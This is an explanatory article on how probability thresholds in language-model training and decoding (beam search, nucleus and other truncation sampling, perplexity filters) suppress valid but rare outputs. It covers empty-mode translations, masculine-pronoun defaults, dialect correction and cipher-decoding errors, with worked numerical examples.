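# How likelihood thresholds suppress valid but improbable outputs of language models

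## How language models score text, and where a probability threshold is applied

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Some very improbable continuations are still good. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the open model Qwen3.5-35B and a short story beginning with "In". The researchers inserted different candidates as the next piece of text, let the model finish each story with its most probable words, and had a judge model score the results out of ten. The top-ranked candidate, "2045", led to a story about the last library and scored ten. The candidate ranked 10,002nd also scored ten, with a story about the last human watering a glowing fern in a place called Eco-Station 42. The candidate ranked 208th, "eeded", produced a sentence starting "Ineeded"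 and scored seven, which was too low to pass.

The Eco-Station story is a low-prior response, meaning that a pretrained model assigns it little probability before anyone checks whether it is good. Many systems built on language models would drop or disfavour it through a likelihood gate, which is any rule that admits, drops or down-weights an output according to its probability under a pretrained model. Gates remove a great deal of nonsense, but they also remove valid rare text, such as minority dialects, precise but uncommon words, odd but correct solutions and new ideas. How much good text is lost, and whether another rule could catch the nonsense while losing less of it, depends on the task and on where the gate is applied.

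### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each position, it computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The conversion never yields exactly zero, so even an absurd token has some probability. A few tokens usually have most of the probability, and the many low-probability tokens form the tail.

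Human writers sometimes choose tokens that language models rank as improbable. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how five open models ranked each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. About three quarters of the tokens were among the model's top five, but 4 to 7%, depending on the kind of text, ranked below 100th.

Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to a token or a whole text, given what came before. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). For example, a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001.

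Products like this shrink quickly as the text gets longer. Seven tokens in a row at 0.45 each, a high probability for a single token, already come to about 0.004. People therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and divide by the number of tokens to compare texts of different lengths. In the three-token example the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −4.61, and their average is −2.30. Perplexity, which is higher for less expected text, is the exponential of that average with the sign reversed. Here it is 10, the same as if each token had been drawn from ten equally likely ones.

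One rare word can raise the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one. Replacing the last token of the three-token text with one of probability 0.0001 raises its perplexity from 10 to 46. The same replacement in a 300-token text raises perplexity by about 1.5%.

### Why probable and valid come apart

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its corpus, whether or not that text is true or well made. Aboulalaâ says high probability means "typical, not correct". An output is valid if it meets a standard other than probability, by being correct, grammatical in the speaker's own variety of the language, or fit for the task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues apply this idea to single tokens, counting a token as valid if at least one valid text can still follow it.

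The standard of validity has to be named because it determines which outputs count as valid. The judge in the opening example had instructions to treat any non-English text as a grammar error, and it gave five out of ten to a story containing a Chinese word. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched human labels about 81% of the time, so "valid" in that example is an estimate.

A valid sentence can have a low probability partly because probability reflects what a sentence is about as well as how well formed it is. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". On their account, people on Earth seldom mention several moons, and the rarity of that message lowers the probability more than the grammatical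 error does.

They then pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and tried to tell them apart by raw probability and four adjusted versions of it, using GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. The best of these scores ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models may well encode more about grammar than their probabilities show. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of 25 pretrained models. It separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and related properties such as plausibility did not fully explain the separation.

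Valid answers also compete with one another for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a quiz question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is right, but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is also right but not listed, so a wrong option can score higher. This competition can explain only some errors. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it cannot change the result when the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

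If a question has a thousand equally good answers, a model that assigns them equal probability can give each one at most 0.001. An answer may therefore have a low probability only because many other answers are just as good.

Models also treat some valid text as a departure from a more standard form. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes a case in which five of six models favoured a Standard American English (SAE) continuation of text in AAE.

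The table gives one example of each combination. "Probable" and "improbable" are relative terms in it: they compare an output with its rivals.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | "Valparaíso, Chile", which GPT-5.5 gives again and again when asked for a random city, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues report | "The moon emerge", which GPT-2 rates above "The moons emerge" in the example from Hu and colleagues |
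| **Improbable** | "Imma stay in my room" after a line of AAE, which loses to the SAE wording in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", from the experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues |

A likelihood gate keeps the probable outputs in the top row and removes or thins out the improbable ones in the bottom row. Its designers want to remove the invalid outputs in the bottom right cell, but the gate also suppresses the valid ones in the bottom left.

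### Why a threshold is reasonable at all

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^470 possible texts that are 100 tokens long, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If a text is picked at random from these, low probability is strong evidence that it is gibberish.

Small risks also add up during generation. Aboulalaâ supposes that the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing from it at least once is 1 − 0.97^500, which is almost certain, and the expected number of such draws is 15. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a single bad one can derail the rest. The 3% is illustrative, and the argument treats every tail token as bad. The Eco-Station story shows that some are not, but a few strings like "Ineeded" are enough to spoil a page.

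So the case for a threshold is sound as far as it goes. The catch is that a rule can be right about most of what it rejects and still reject most of the good answers. Some invented numbers show how:

- A question has 60 valid answers in all, and a model proposes 1,012 candidates that include every one of them.
- Twelve candidates are probable, and 10 of those are valid.
- The other 1,000 are improbable, and 50 of those are valid.

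Suppose a threshold rejects 1,000 improbable candidates, 95% of them invalid, and keeps twelve, ten of them valid. Anyone who audits it by sampling the rejects will find about nineteen invalid candidates for every valid one and will probably be satisfied. The retained candidates will look fine too, since most are valid. Yet the threshold has removed 50 of the 60 valid answers, including every rare one. Its precision, the share of retained candidates that are valid, is 83%, but its recall, the share of valid answers that remain reachable, is only 17%.

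Removing the threshold would keep all 60 valid answers but also 952 bad ones, so precision would fall below 6%. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite for a computer program, checks answers without relying on their probability, so it could go through all 1,012 candidates and keep only the 60 valid ones. Where no verifier exists, or where running it a thousand times is impractical, the threshold may be the best tool available.

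How much the loss matters also depends on the use. The ten remaining answers are enough for someone who needs one good answer, but most of the value is lost for someone who needs the full range or whose own way of speaking is among the fifty removed.

### Four places for a gate

Developers can apply a probability threshold when choosing training text, during fine-tuning, during decoding, or when deciding whether to accept a finished output.

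Developers get most of their training text from the web, much of which is spam or junk. They can filter this text by scoring each document with an existing language model and discarding those with high perplexity. Training a model only to predict the next token in the remaining text produces a base model.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it. Instruction training continues next-token prediction on examples of requests paired with good replies. Preference training uses comparisons between replies, usually made by people, to raise the probability of the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a reward scores them (for example, by whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning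 too, with a reward learned from the comparisons.

Fine-tuning typically restricts a model by comparing its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved at the start of fine-tuning. A KL penalty discourages the model in training from moving away from the reference model.

Decoding turns probabilities into text. The system may look for the single most probable output, or it may cut off the least probable tokens and draw at random from the rest. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen value p. Aboulalaâ describes this kind of sampling as the norm in conversational systems as of 2026, and adds that several leading models no longer accept custom settings, so even users who know about the cutoff cannot loosen it.

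The last place a threshold can be applied is to a finished output, when a system scores a complete answer and accepts or rejects it. This happens when a system picks the most probable option in a multiple-choice test, as in the whirlpool bath example, or when a safety rule blocks a response because other models assign it a low probability.

The four thresholds can apply one after another to the same text. If a training filter reduces the amount of writing in some dialect, a model trained on the filtered data will probably assign that dialect less probability, making text in it more likely to fail each later threshold.

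### Hard exclusion and soft down-weighting

Truncation is a gate that sets the probability of some tokens to zero just before the system samples one. Top-k sampling, for instance, keeps the k most probable tokens and removes all the others.

Other gates are soft, meaning they shift the odds of outputs without excluding any. The standard example in decoding is temperature, a setting T that raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one token is a hundred times as probable as another. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio becomes 10,000 to 1, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 10 to 1. A KL penalty is also soft, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

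A training filter excludes a document outright, but the model trained on the remaining text still assigns some probability to similar writing.

The difference between low probability and hard exclusion matters most when sampling many times. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws, and a verifier can then pick it out. If a threshold removes even one token the reply needs, the reply will never appear, however many draws are made, because its likelihood is the product of its token probabilities and one of them is now zero.

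Over a long text, soft suppression can have nearly the same effect as a hard cutoff. If a rule makes each of twenty tokens ten times less probable, the whole passage becomes 10^20 times less probable, and in practice the model will never generate it.

Garcés Arias and colleagues stress that the tokens removed by a hard cutoff depend on both the model and the cutoff rule. Different tokens fall below the cutoff when the model changes. Loosening the rule restores some of the removed tokens without retraining, but it also restores unsuitable tokens ranked near them.

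## Choosing the single most probable output: machine translation and simple ciphers

The strictest likelihood threshold keeps only the most probable output. Developers of machine translation systems have long aimed for this, on the assumption that the most probable translation is also the best. Finding that translation requires a search, because a model gives probabilities for only one token at a time.

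### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding adds the most probable next token to the text at each step. It never revises earlier tokens, so it can miss the most probable sentence.

Suppose a model continues "She moved to", with whole words as tokens. It gives "San" a probability of 0.5 and "New" 0.4. After "San", the next word is "Francisco" (0.4), "Diego" (0.35) or "Antonio" (0.25). After "New", it is "York" (0.9) or "Orleans" (0.1). Greedy decoding picks "San" and then "Francisco", with a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. "New York" is more probable, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding rules it out by picking "San" first.

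Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once. With a beam size of 2, it runs as follows:

1. Keep the two most probable first words, "San" and "New".
2. Extend each with every possible next word and multiply the probabilities.
3. Keep the two best results, "New York" (0.36) and "San Francisco" (0.20), and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until the best candidate ends with the token that marks the end of the text.

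Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam size of 1. Neither method involves chance, so "San Diego", with a probability of 0.175, never appears, although it is almost as probable as "San Francisco".

### The empty translation

Beam search only approximates the most probable output, which statisticians call the mode. A larger beam gets closer to the mode, so it should produce better translations if the mode were the best one. *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 survey, shows quality on an English–German test peaking at a beam size of 10 and then falling as the translations become too short.

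In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed the true mode, the single translation the model rates most probable. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation less probable than the best complete one found so far and still be certain of finding the mode. They tested an English-to-German model built on the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, on 2,169 news sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string.

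The table compares the search methods. BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search gave decent translations largely because it failed to find what it was looking for.

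An empty translation can be the most probable output because it consists of only one token, the end marker. A translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.00002, so the empty translation is more probable if the model gives the end marker a higher probability than that at the start. The problem is worst for long sentences, and for those above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

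Simple fixes helped only partly. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought lengths back to normal, but on the subset of sentences they could test this way, exact search scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

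### Using the whole distribution

Stahlberg and Byrne saw a fault in the models, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on searching for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence without truncation.

The probability was spread very thinly across translations. On German–English news, in both directions, the 1,000 draws covered less than 10% of the total probability on average, and for over 40% of sentences no two draws were the same. The empty string appeared for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and then only about once per 1,000 draws. The most probable output can therefore still be very rare. The random translations also resembled human ones more closely in length and word choice than the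 beam search outputs.

A single random draw is still a poor translation on average. Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed going back to an older method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate that is most similar to the model's other outputs. Given S sampled translations y₁ to y_S and a similarity measure u, it chooses the candidate h with the highest average:

(1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

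This example uses five invented samples, and u is the share of words that two translations have in common. Each candidate's average includes its comparison with itself.

| Sampled translation | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The meeting starts at noon | 0.64 |
| The meeting starts at midday | 0.60 |
| The meeting begins at noon | 0.56 |
| The session starts at twelve | 0.52 |
| (empty) | 0.20 |

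The empty string loses because it resembles none of the other candidates. But the least usual of the four real translations also scores lowest of the four, although nothing is wrong with it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids absurd modes but still favours typical wording over rare wording.

In their experiment, Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, another measure of overlap between translations. Averaged over the six test sets, the method scored 28.8, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single random draw. It scored clearly higher than beam search when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, clearly lower between English and German, and slightly lower from Nepali and Sinhala into English. When the researchers used the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples, the score rose to 32.0, so the samples included better translations than either method chose.

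The 2024 thesis *Making the Most of your Model* also describes the mode as inadequate for translation, but it examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that search for probable outputs can still be useful.

### Lost pronouns and lost word forms

Empty translations are easy to spot. A system that always picks the likelier of two acceptable words does damage that no single sentence reveals.

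Suppose 1,000 sentences each refer to a doctor whose gender is unclear from the text, and 600 of the doctors are men and 400 are women. A well-calibrated model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4 each time. Always choosing "he" gets 600 pronouns right, but none of the 400 that refer to women. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gets only 520 right on average, including 160 that refer to women.

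Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in German-to-English translation in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. Where the human translation had "she", the system also produced "she" 35% of the time with random sampling and 4% of the time with beam search. For "her", the share fell from 33% to 2%, while the system matched male pronouns more often with beam search.

Some of the gap may come from the beam search model's lack of training. Beam search normally gives much higher BLEU, so the researchers stopped training that model after a third of one pass through the data to compare the two methods at equal quality. Fully trained models showed the same tendency, however, and beam search favoured the more common pronouns. In translation into English, it favoured male pronouns. In translation into German, it favoured "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and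 is therefore more common than "er" ("he").

The loss extends well beyond pronouns. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of translation system for English–French and English–Spanish, using about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then had each system translate the sentences it had trained on, which is easier than translating new ones. The output was still less varied than the original text on all nine of their measures. Words outside the 2,000 most frequent made up 13.6% of the original French text but 11.7% of the Transformer's version.

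Grammatical forms also became less varied. The feminine "présidente" occurred 1,490 times in the original French and 617 times in the Transformer's translation, a drop of 59%. The masculine "président" fell by less than 1%. Vanmassenhove and colleagues accept that a narrower vocabulary can be welcome, for example where a technical text needs consistent terms. Losing word forms is worse because the missing form may be the only grammatical one. Their comparison does not separate the effects of decoding and training, so beam search may be responsible for only part of the loss.

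Language models that translate still show the masculine default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and TowerBase, a model built for translation, used masculine forms about 85% of the time when the source contained no clue to gender. TowerInstruct, an instruction-tuned relative, used feminine forms in about 25% of cases. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found a preference for masculine job titles in translations from Basque, which does not mark gender, in every system tested, including language models. *ConGA* (2026) found the same default in translations from English. These counts come from finished translations, so they don't show how much of the default comes from decoding and how much from the probabilities the models learned.

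Recent evidence on vocabulary is more limited. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) shows that the variety of words in machine-translated English web text depends on the source language and is lowest for translations from Kinyarwanda. These differences between source languages do not establish that machine translations have a less varied vocabulary than human writing.

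### Codes with one correct answer

Unlike a sentence, which can be translated well in many ways, a coded message has only one correct decoding, so how common the message is should not affect whether a model decodes it correctly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using tasks that included rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding.

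The messages came in three sets: 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, the same sentences with some words replaced by improbable but grammatical ones, and the sentences of the second set with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy.

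McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the candidate is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a first factor of zero, making the second irrelevant, but models are imperfect decoders. Suppose the coded letters fit "owl" with a weight of 0.9 and "own" with a weight of 0.05, but "own" is a thousand times more common at that point in the sentence. The product is then 0.9 for "owl" and 50 for "own", so "own" scores much higher. If "own" were only ten times more common, its product would be 0.5, and "owl" would score higher. The researchers suggest only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they literally do it.

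GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when it decoded a sentence about building "a bridge of their owl" and wrote "own" instead of "owl". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". On a set of such sentences, both models gave the expected word more often than the correct one. With a rarer code that shifts letters by ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines instead of the message, such as "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues note that the same tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing error.

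The model gave "owl" too low a probability, and greedy decoding left no chance of choosing it over "own". No cutoff was involved. Encoding "own" in rot-13 would have revealed the error, since it gives "bja" and the message had "bjy".

### Do reasoning models still make these errors?

Working step by step helps, but it does not remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode single words one letter at a time, across all 25 possible shifts. This raised its accuracy from zero on most shifts to an average of 32% across all of them. Accuracy still ranged from 70% for common words such as "mariner" to 26% for strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

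OpenAI then trained o1 to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the earlier tests on its preview version. On the cipher, it scored 92% for the most probable sentences, compared with GPT-4's 51%, and 47% for the least probable, compared with GPT-4's 13%. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the correct answer, the model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when that answer was improbable.

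A related weakness nearly disappeared between GPT-4 and o1-preview. When asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, a rare version of a common task, GPT-4 scored 3% and o1-preview scored 99.9%.

Much stronger models have replaced o1 since, so the 45-point gap is a measurement from 2024 and may well be smaller now. Newer studies bear on the question less directly:

- Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, but each model favoured particular shifts.
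- In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 received text in an unknown code and had to guess the language. It consistently guessed English when the text was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. This is a much harder task than rot-13, as the model did not know the rule.
- Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that eight recent models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Counterintuitive exercises may be harder for other reasons too.
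- *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested questions about complicated sentences, some plausible and some not. On hard questions about one level of complicated sentence, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18% to 59% for plausible sentences and from 16% to 61% for implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek, by contrast, gained more on the plausible sentences.

The first two results fit the Bayesian account, which predicts that models will favor familiar answers when the evidence is weak or absent. The last suggests that reasoning can remove a bias towards plausible answers in some models. None of them measures how well a current model decodes an improbable message when it has the rule. A model that can write and run a short program should do this easily, since the program's output does not depend on how probable the message is.

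### Where the most probable answer is the best one

Choosing the mode is justified for closed questions. If only an exactly correct answer counts, an answer's expected score is the probability that it is correct, so the most probable answer is the best choice. Eikema and Aziz note that minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the mode when the utility u is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, greedy decoding returns it every time, while a random draw returns it seven times in ten. Majority voting over several attempts relies on a similar idea, which *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes as correct reasoning converging more often than incorrect reasoning.

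This justification assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly correct. With the ciphers, they were wrong in a predictable direction, and someone decoding surnames, part numbers or passwords would regularly encounter correct answers that are improbable under the model. The justification also fails for translation, where an exact match is the wrong standard because a translation can be excellent without matching any particular reference. A rule designed for exact matches may then select an empty translation.

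The pronoun example is harder to dismiss because the probabilities are right and each choice is the best available guess. The harm appears only when choosing the most probable output produces the same guess a thousand times. A user who wants a single answer has little reason to object to this rule, but a company that translates every document it publishes has reason to. When the source leaves the gender open, the company could ask the author or offer both forms instead of having the model guess.

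## Nucleus sampling and the human words it makes unreachable

Stories, articles and chat replies have no single correct wording, and searching for the most probable wording produces a different failure from the empty translations. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, produced a mention of "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a puzzling quotation about lunch.

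"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" compared the methods on 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding ended in a repeating loop 74% of the time and beam search 29% of the time, compared with 0.3% for human text. GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, so a loop became more likely to continue the longer it ran. Pure sampling avoided loops, but its text had a perplexity of 22.7, compared with 12.4 for human text and 1.5 for greedy decoding. Human text was therefore much less predictable to the model than greedy output, but more predictable than pure samples.

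Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the most probable text would not read like human writing even with a better model trained in the same way, because people avoid stating the obvious. They attribute the incoherence of pure sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together are sampled too often. Nucleus sampling cuts off this tail. With p set to 0.95, it produced text with a perplexity of 13.1, and 0.4% of passages fell into loops. Both figures are close to those for human text.

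Nucleus sampling also scored best on HUSE, which measures how hard it is to tell machine text from human text using readers' ratings and the model's own probabilities. It scored 0.97, compared with 0.94 for top-k sampling with a large k and 0.67 for pure sampling. The researchers had to mix some of the untruncated distribution back into both truncated methods to get those scores. Without it, both scored close to zero, even though readers liked their text. A human passage has zero probability under a truncated model if it contains even one excluded token, which makes it easy to identify as human.

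### Six ways to cut the tail

After any truncation rule removes tokens, the system divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. The rules differ only in which tokens they keep.

In the table, P(v) is the probability of token v, and P_max is the highest probability at that position. The entropy h = −Σ P(v) log P(v), with natural logarithms, measures how widely the probability is spread.

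| Rule | Which tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | Those with rank(v) ≤ k |
| Top-p (nucleus) | The first j tokens in order of probability, where j is the smallest number with P(v₁) + … + P(v_j) ≥ p |
| Min-p | Those with P(v) ≥ m × P_max |
| Epsilon | Those with P(v) > ε |
| Eta | Those with P(v) > min(ε, √ε × e^(−h)) |
| Locally typical | Those whose −log P(v) is closest to h, added in order until their probabilities sum to at least τ |

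Suppose a model gives seven tokens probabilities of 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and gives twenty more tokens 0.001 each.

- Top-k with k = 5 keeps five tokens, as it would for any other distribution.
- Top-p with p = 0.9 also keeps five. The first four sum to 0.89, and the fifth brings the total to 0.93.
- Min-p with m = 0.1 keeps four. Its threshold is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, which the fifth token just misses.
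- Epsilon sampling with a floor of 0.01 keeps seven.

Temperature can change these results if the system applies it before truncation. At a temperature of 0.7, the combined probability of the top three tokens rises from 82% to 92%, so top-p 0.9 keeps only those three. At a temperature of 2, the combined probability of the twenty tail tokens rises from 2% to 21%, and top-p 0.9 keeps eleven of them. At that temperature, min-p 0.1 keeps the first seven tokens and none of the tail, because its threshold depends only on the top token. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) proposed min-p largely for such high temperatures.

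*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a different weakness of top-p, which epsilon and eta sampling address. When one token has most of the probability, top-p can remove all the others. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 makes it impossible to write about any other Donald. After "My name", it keeps only "is", which rules out "was". Top-p 0.95 can remove a token with a probability of almost 0.05, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000.

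A fixed floor keeps these alternatives but removes too many words when the probability is spread widely. After "The", thousands of words are reasonable, but each has a small probability, so a fixed floor removes most of them. Eta sampling lowers the floor when the entropy is high. With ε = 0.0009, the floor is normally 0.0009, but when the entropy equals that of 1,000 equally likely tokens, it falls to 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003.

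Locally typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprise, −log P(v), is close to the entropy, which is the average surprise over the model's distribution. It can therefore remove the most probable token for being too predictable.

### Why truncation works

Hewitt and colleagues explain the benefit of truncation by treating a model's distribution as a mixture:

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

One account treats a language model's distribution as a mixture of P_true, the real distribution of human text, and Q, which is close to uniform noise, with the weight λ on P_true near 1. The noise comes from training, where a model incurs an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to a word that then occurs, so it learns to give every word a little probability. On this account, truncation tries to remove the noise.

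Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give thresholds a solid defence in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. But the guarantee applies only to the tokens that are kept. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, the true probability of a real continuation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no cutoff is guaranteed to keep every real continuation.

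### How often the writer's own word is excluded

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the loss with the exclusion rate, the share of human-chosen tokens that a rule makes impossible. They ran human texts through a model one token at a time and checked whether the writer's next token was in the set T_t that the rule would keep at that position:

exclusion rate = (number of positions t where x_t is not in T_t) / (total number of positions)

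Across five open models and three kinds of human-written text, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 18.1% of tokens, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded 8.0%. The share excluded by top-k ranged from 15.7% for news to 20.4% for encyclopedia articles, which fits the articles' specialised vocabulary.

In a second analysis, the researchers added the less common rules. It used the same models but a slightly different procedure, so its figures for top-k and top-p are a little higher.

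| Rule and setting | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 |

The 8 to 9% exclusion rate for top-p 0.9 is largely a consequence of the setting. Top-p 0.9 discards about 8% of the model's probability on average, and writers used the discarded tokens about as often as the model's probabilities implied. The same match held closely for every rule in the table. Raising p to 0.99 cut the exclusion rate to 0.8% but let in many more tokens.

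A fairer way to compare rules is by how many tokens each must keep to retain a given share of human choices. Probability floors do well by this measure. In every model, both epsilon and eta sampling had a setting that excluded 23 to 38% fewer human tokens than top-p 0.9 while keeping a smaller set on average. With Falcon2-11B, for example, epsilon sampling cut the exclusion rate from 10.1% to 6.2% and the average set from 53 tokens to 39.

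Locally typical sampling did no better than top-p. At the same retained probability, their exclusion rates were within 0.1 percentage points of each other in every model. The human word choices that top-p excludes are mostly surprising ones, which locally typical sampling also excludes because they are atypical.

Truncation mainly excludes the words that carry a sentence's meaning. In a separate test with three small GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". With k = 50, it excluded 24% and 3%. Stronger models would probably exclude fewer of both, so the gap matters more here than the exact percentages. The gap probably arises because only a few function words fit at a given point in a sentence, while dozens of nouns might.

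### From tokens to passages

A loss of 8% per token accumulates over a passage. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible texts as a tree that truncation prunes. Cutting a branch removes every text that continues from it.

If each token had an independent 92% chance of surviving, a 20-token sentence would have about a 19% chance (0.92^20) of surviving intact. For 100 tokens, the chance would be about 0.02%.

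Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation, because exclusions can depend on one another. A rare surname may have several tokens excluded, while the plain sentence after it has none. For example, 25 sentences of 20 tokens each might have 40 of their 500 tokens excluded. If the exclusions come in clusters of four, each in a different sentence, they affect only ten sentences, and 60% of the sentences remain reachable instead of 19%. The figure for real text could be well above 19%.

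When nucleus sampling makes a sentence unreachable, the model may still be able to make the same point in more common words. Losing the exact wording hardly matters in a weather report, but it may matter a great deal in a poem or in a sentence that depends on one exact term.

### Less common words under default settings

Most of the tokens counted in an exclusion rate are easy to predict. In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) looked only at moderately rare words. They randomly chose 100 words ranked between 10,000th and 40,000th in frequency on the web, including "crimson", "folly", "dubious" and "bedside". For each word, they found ten passages in old books that used it, giving 1,000 contexts in all.

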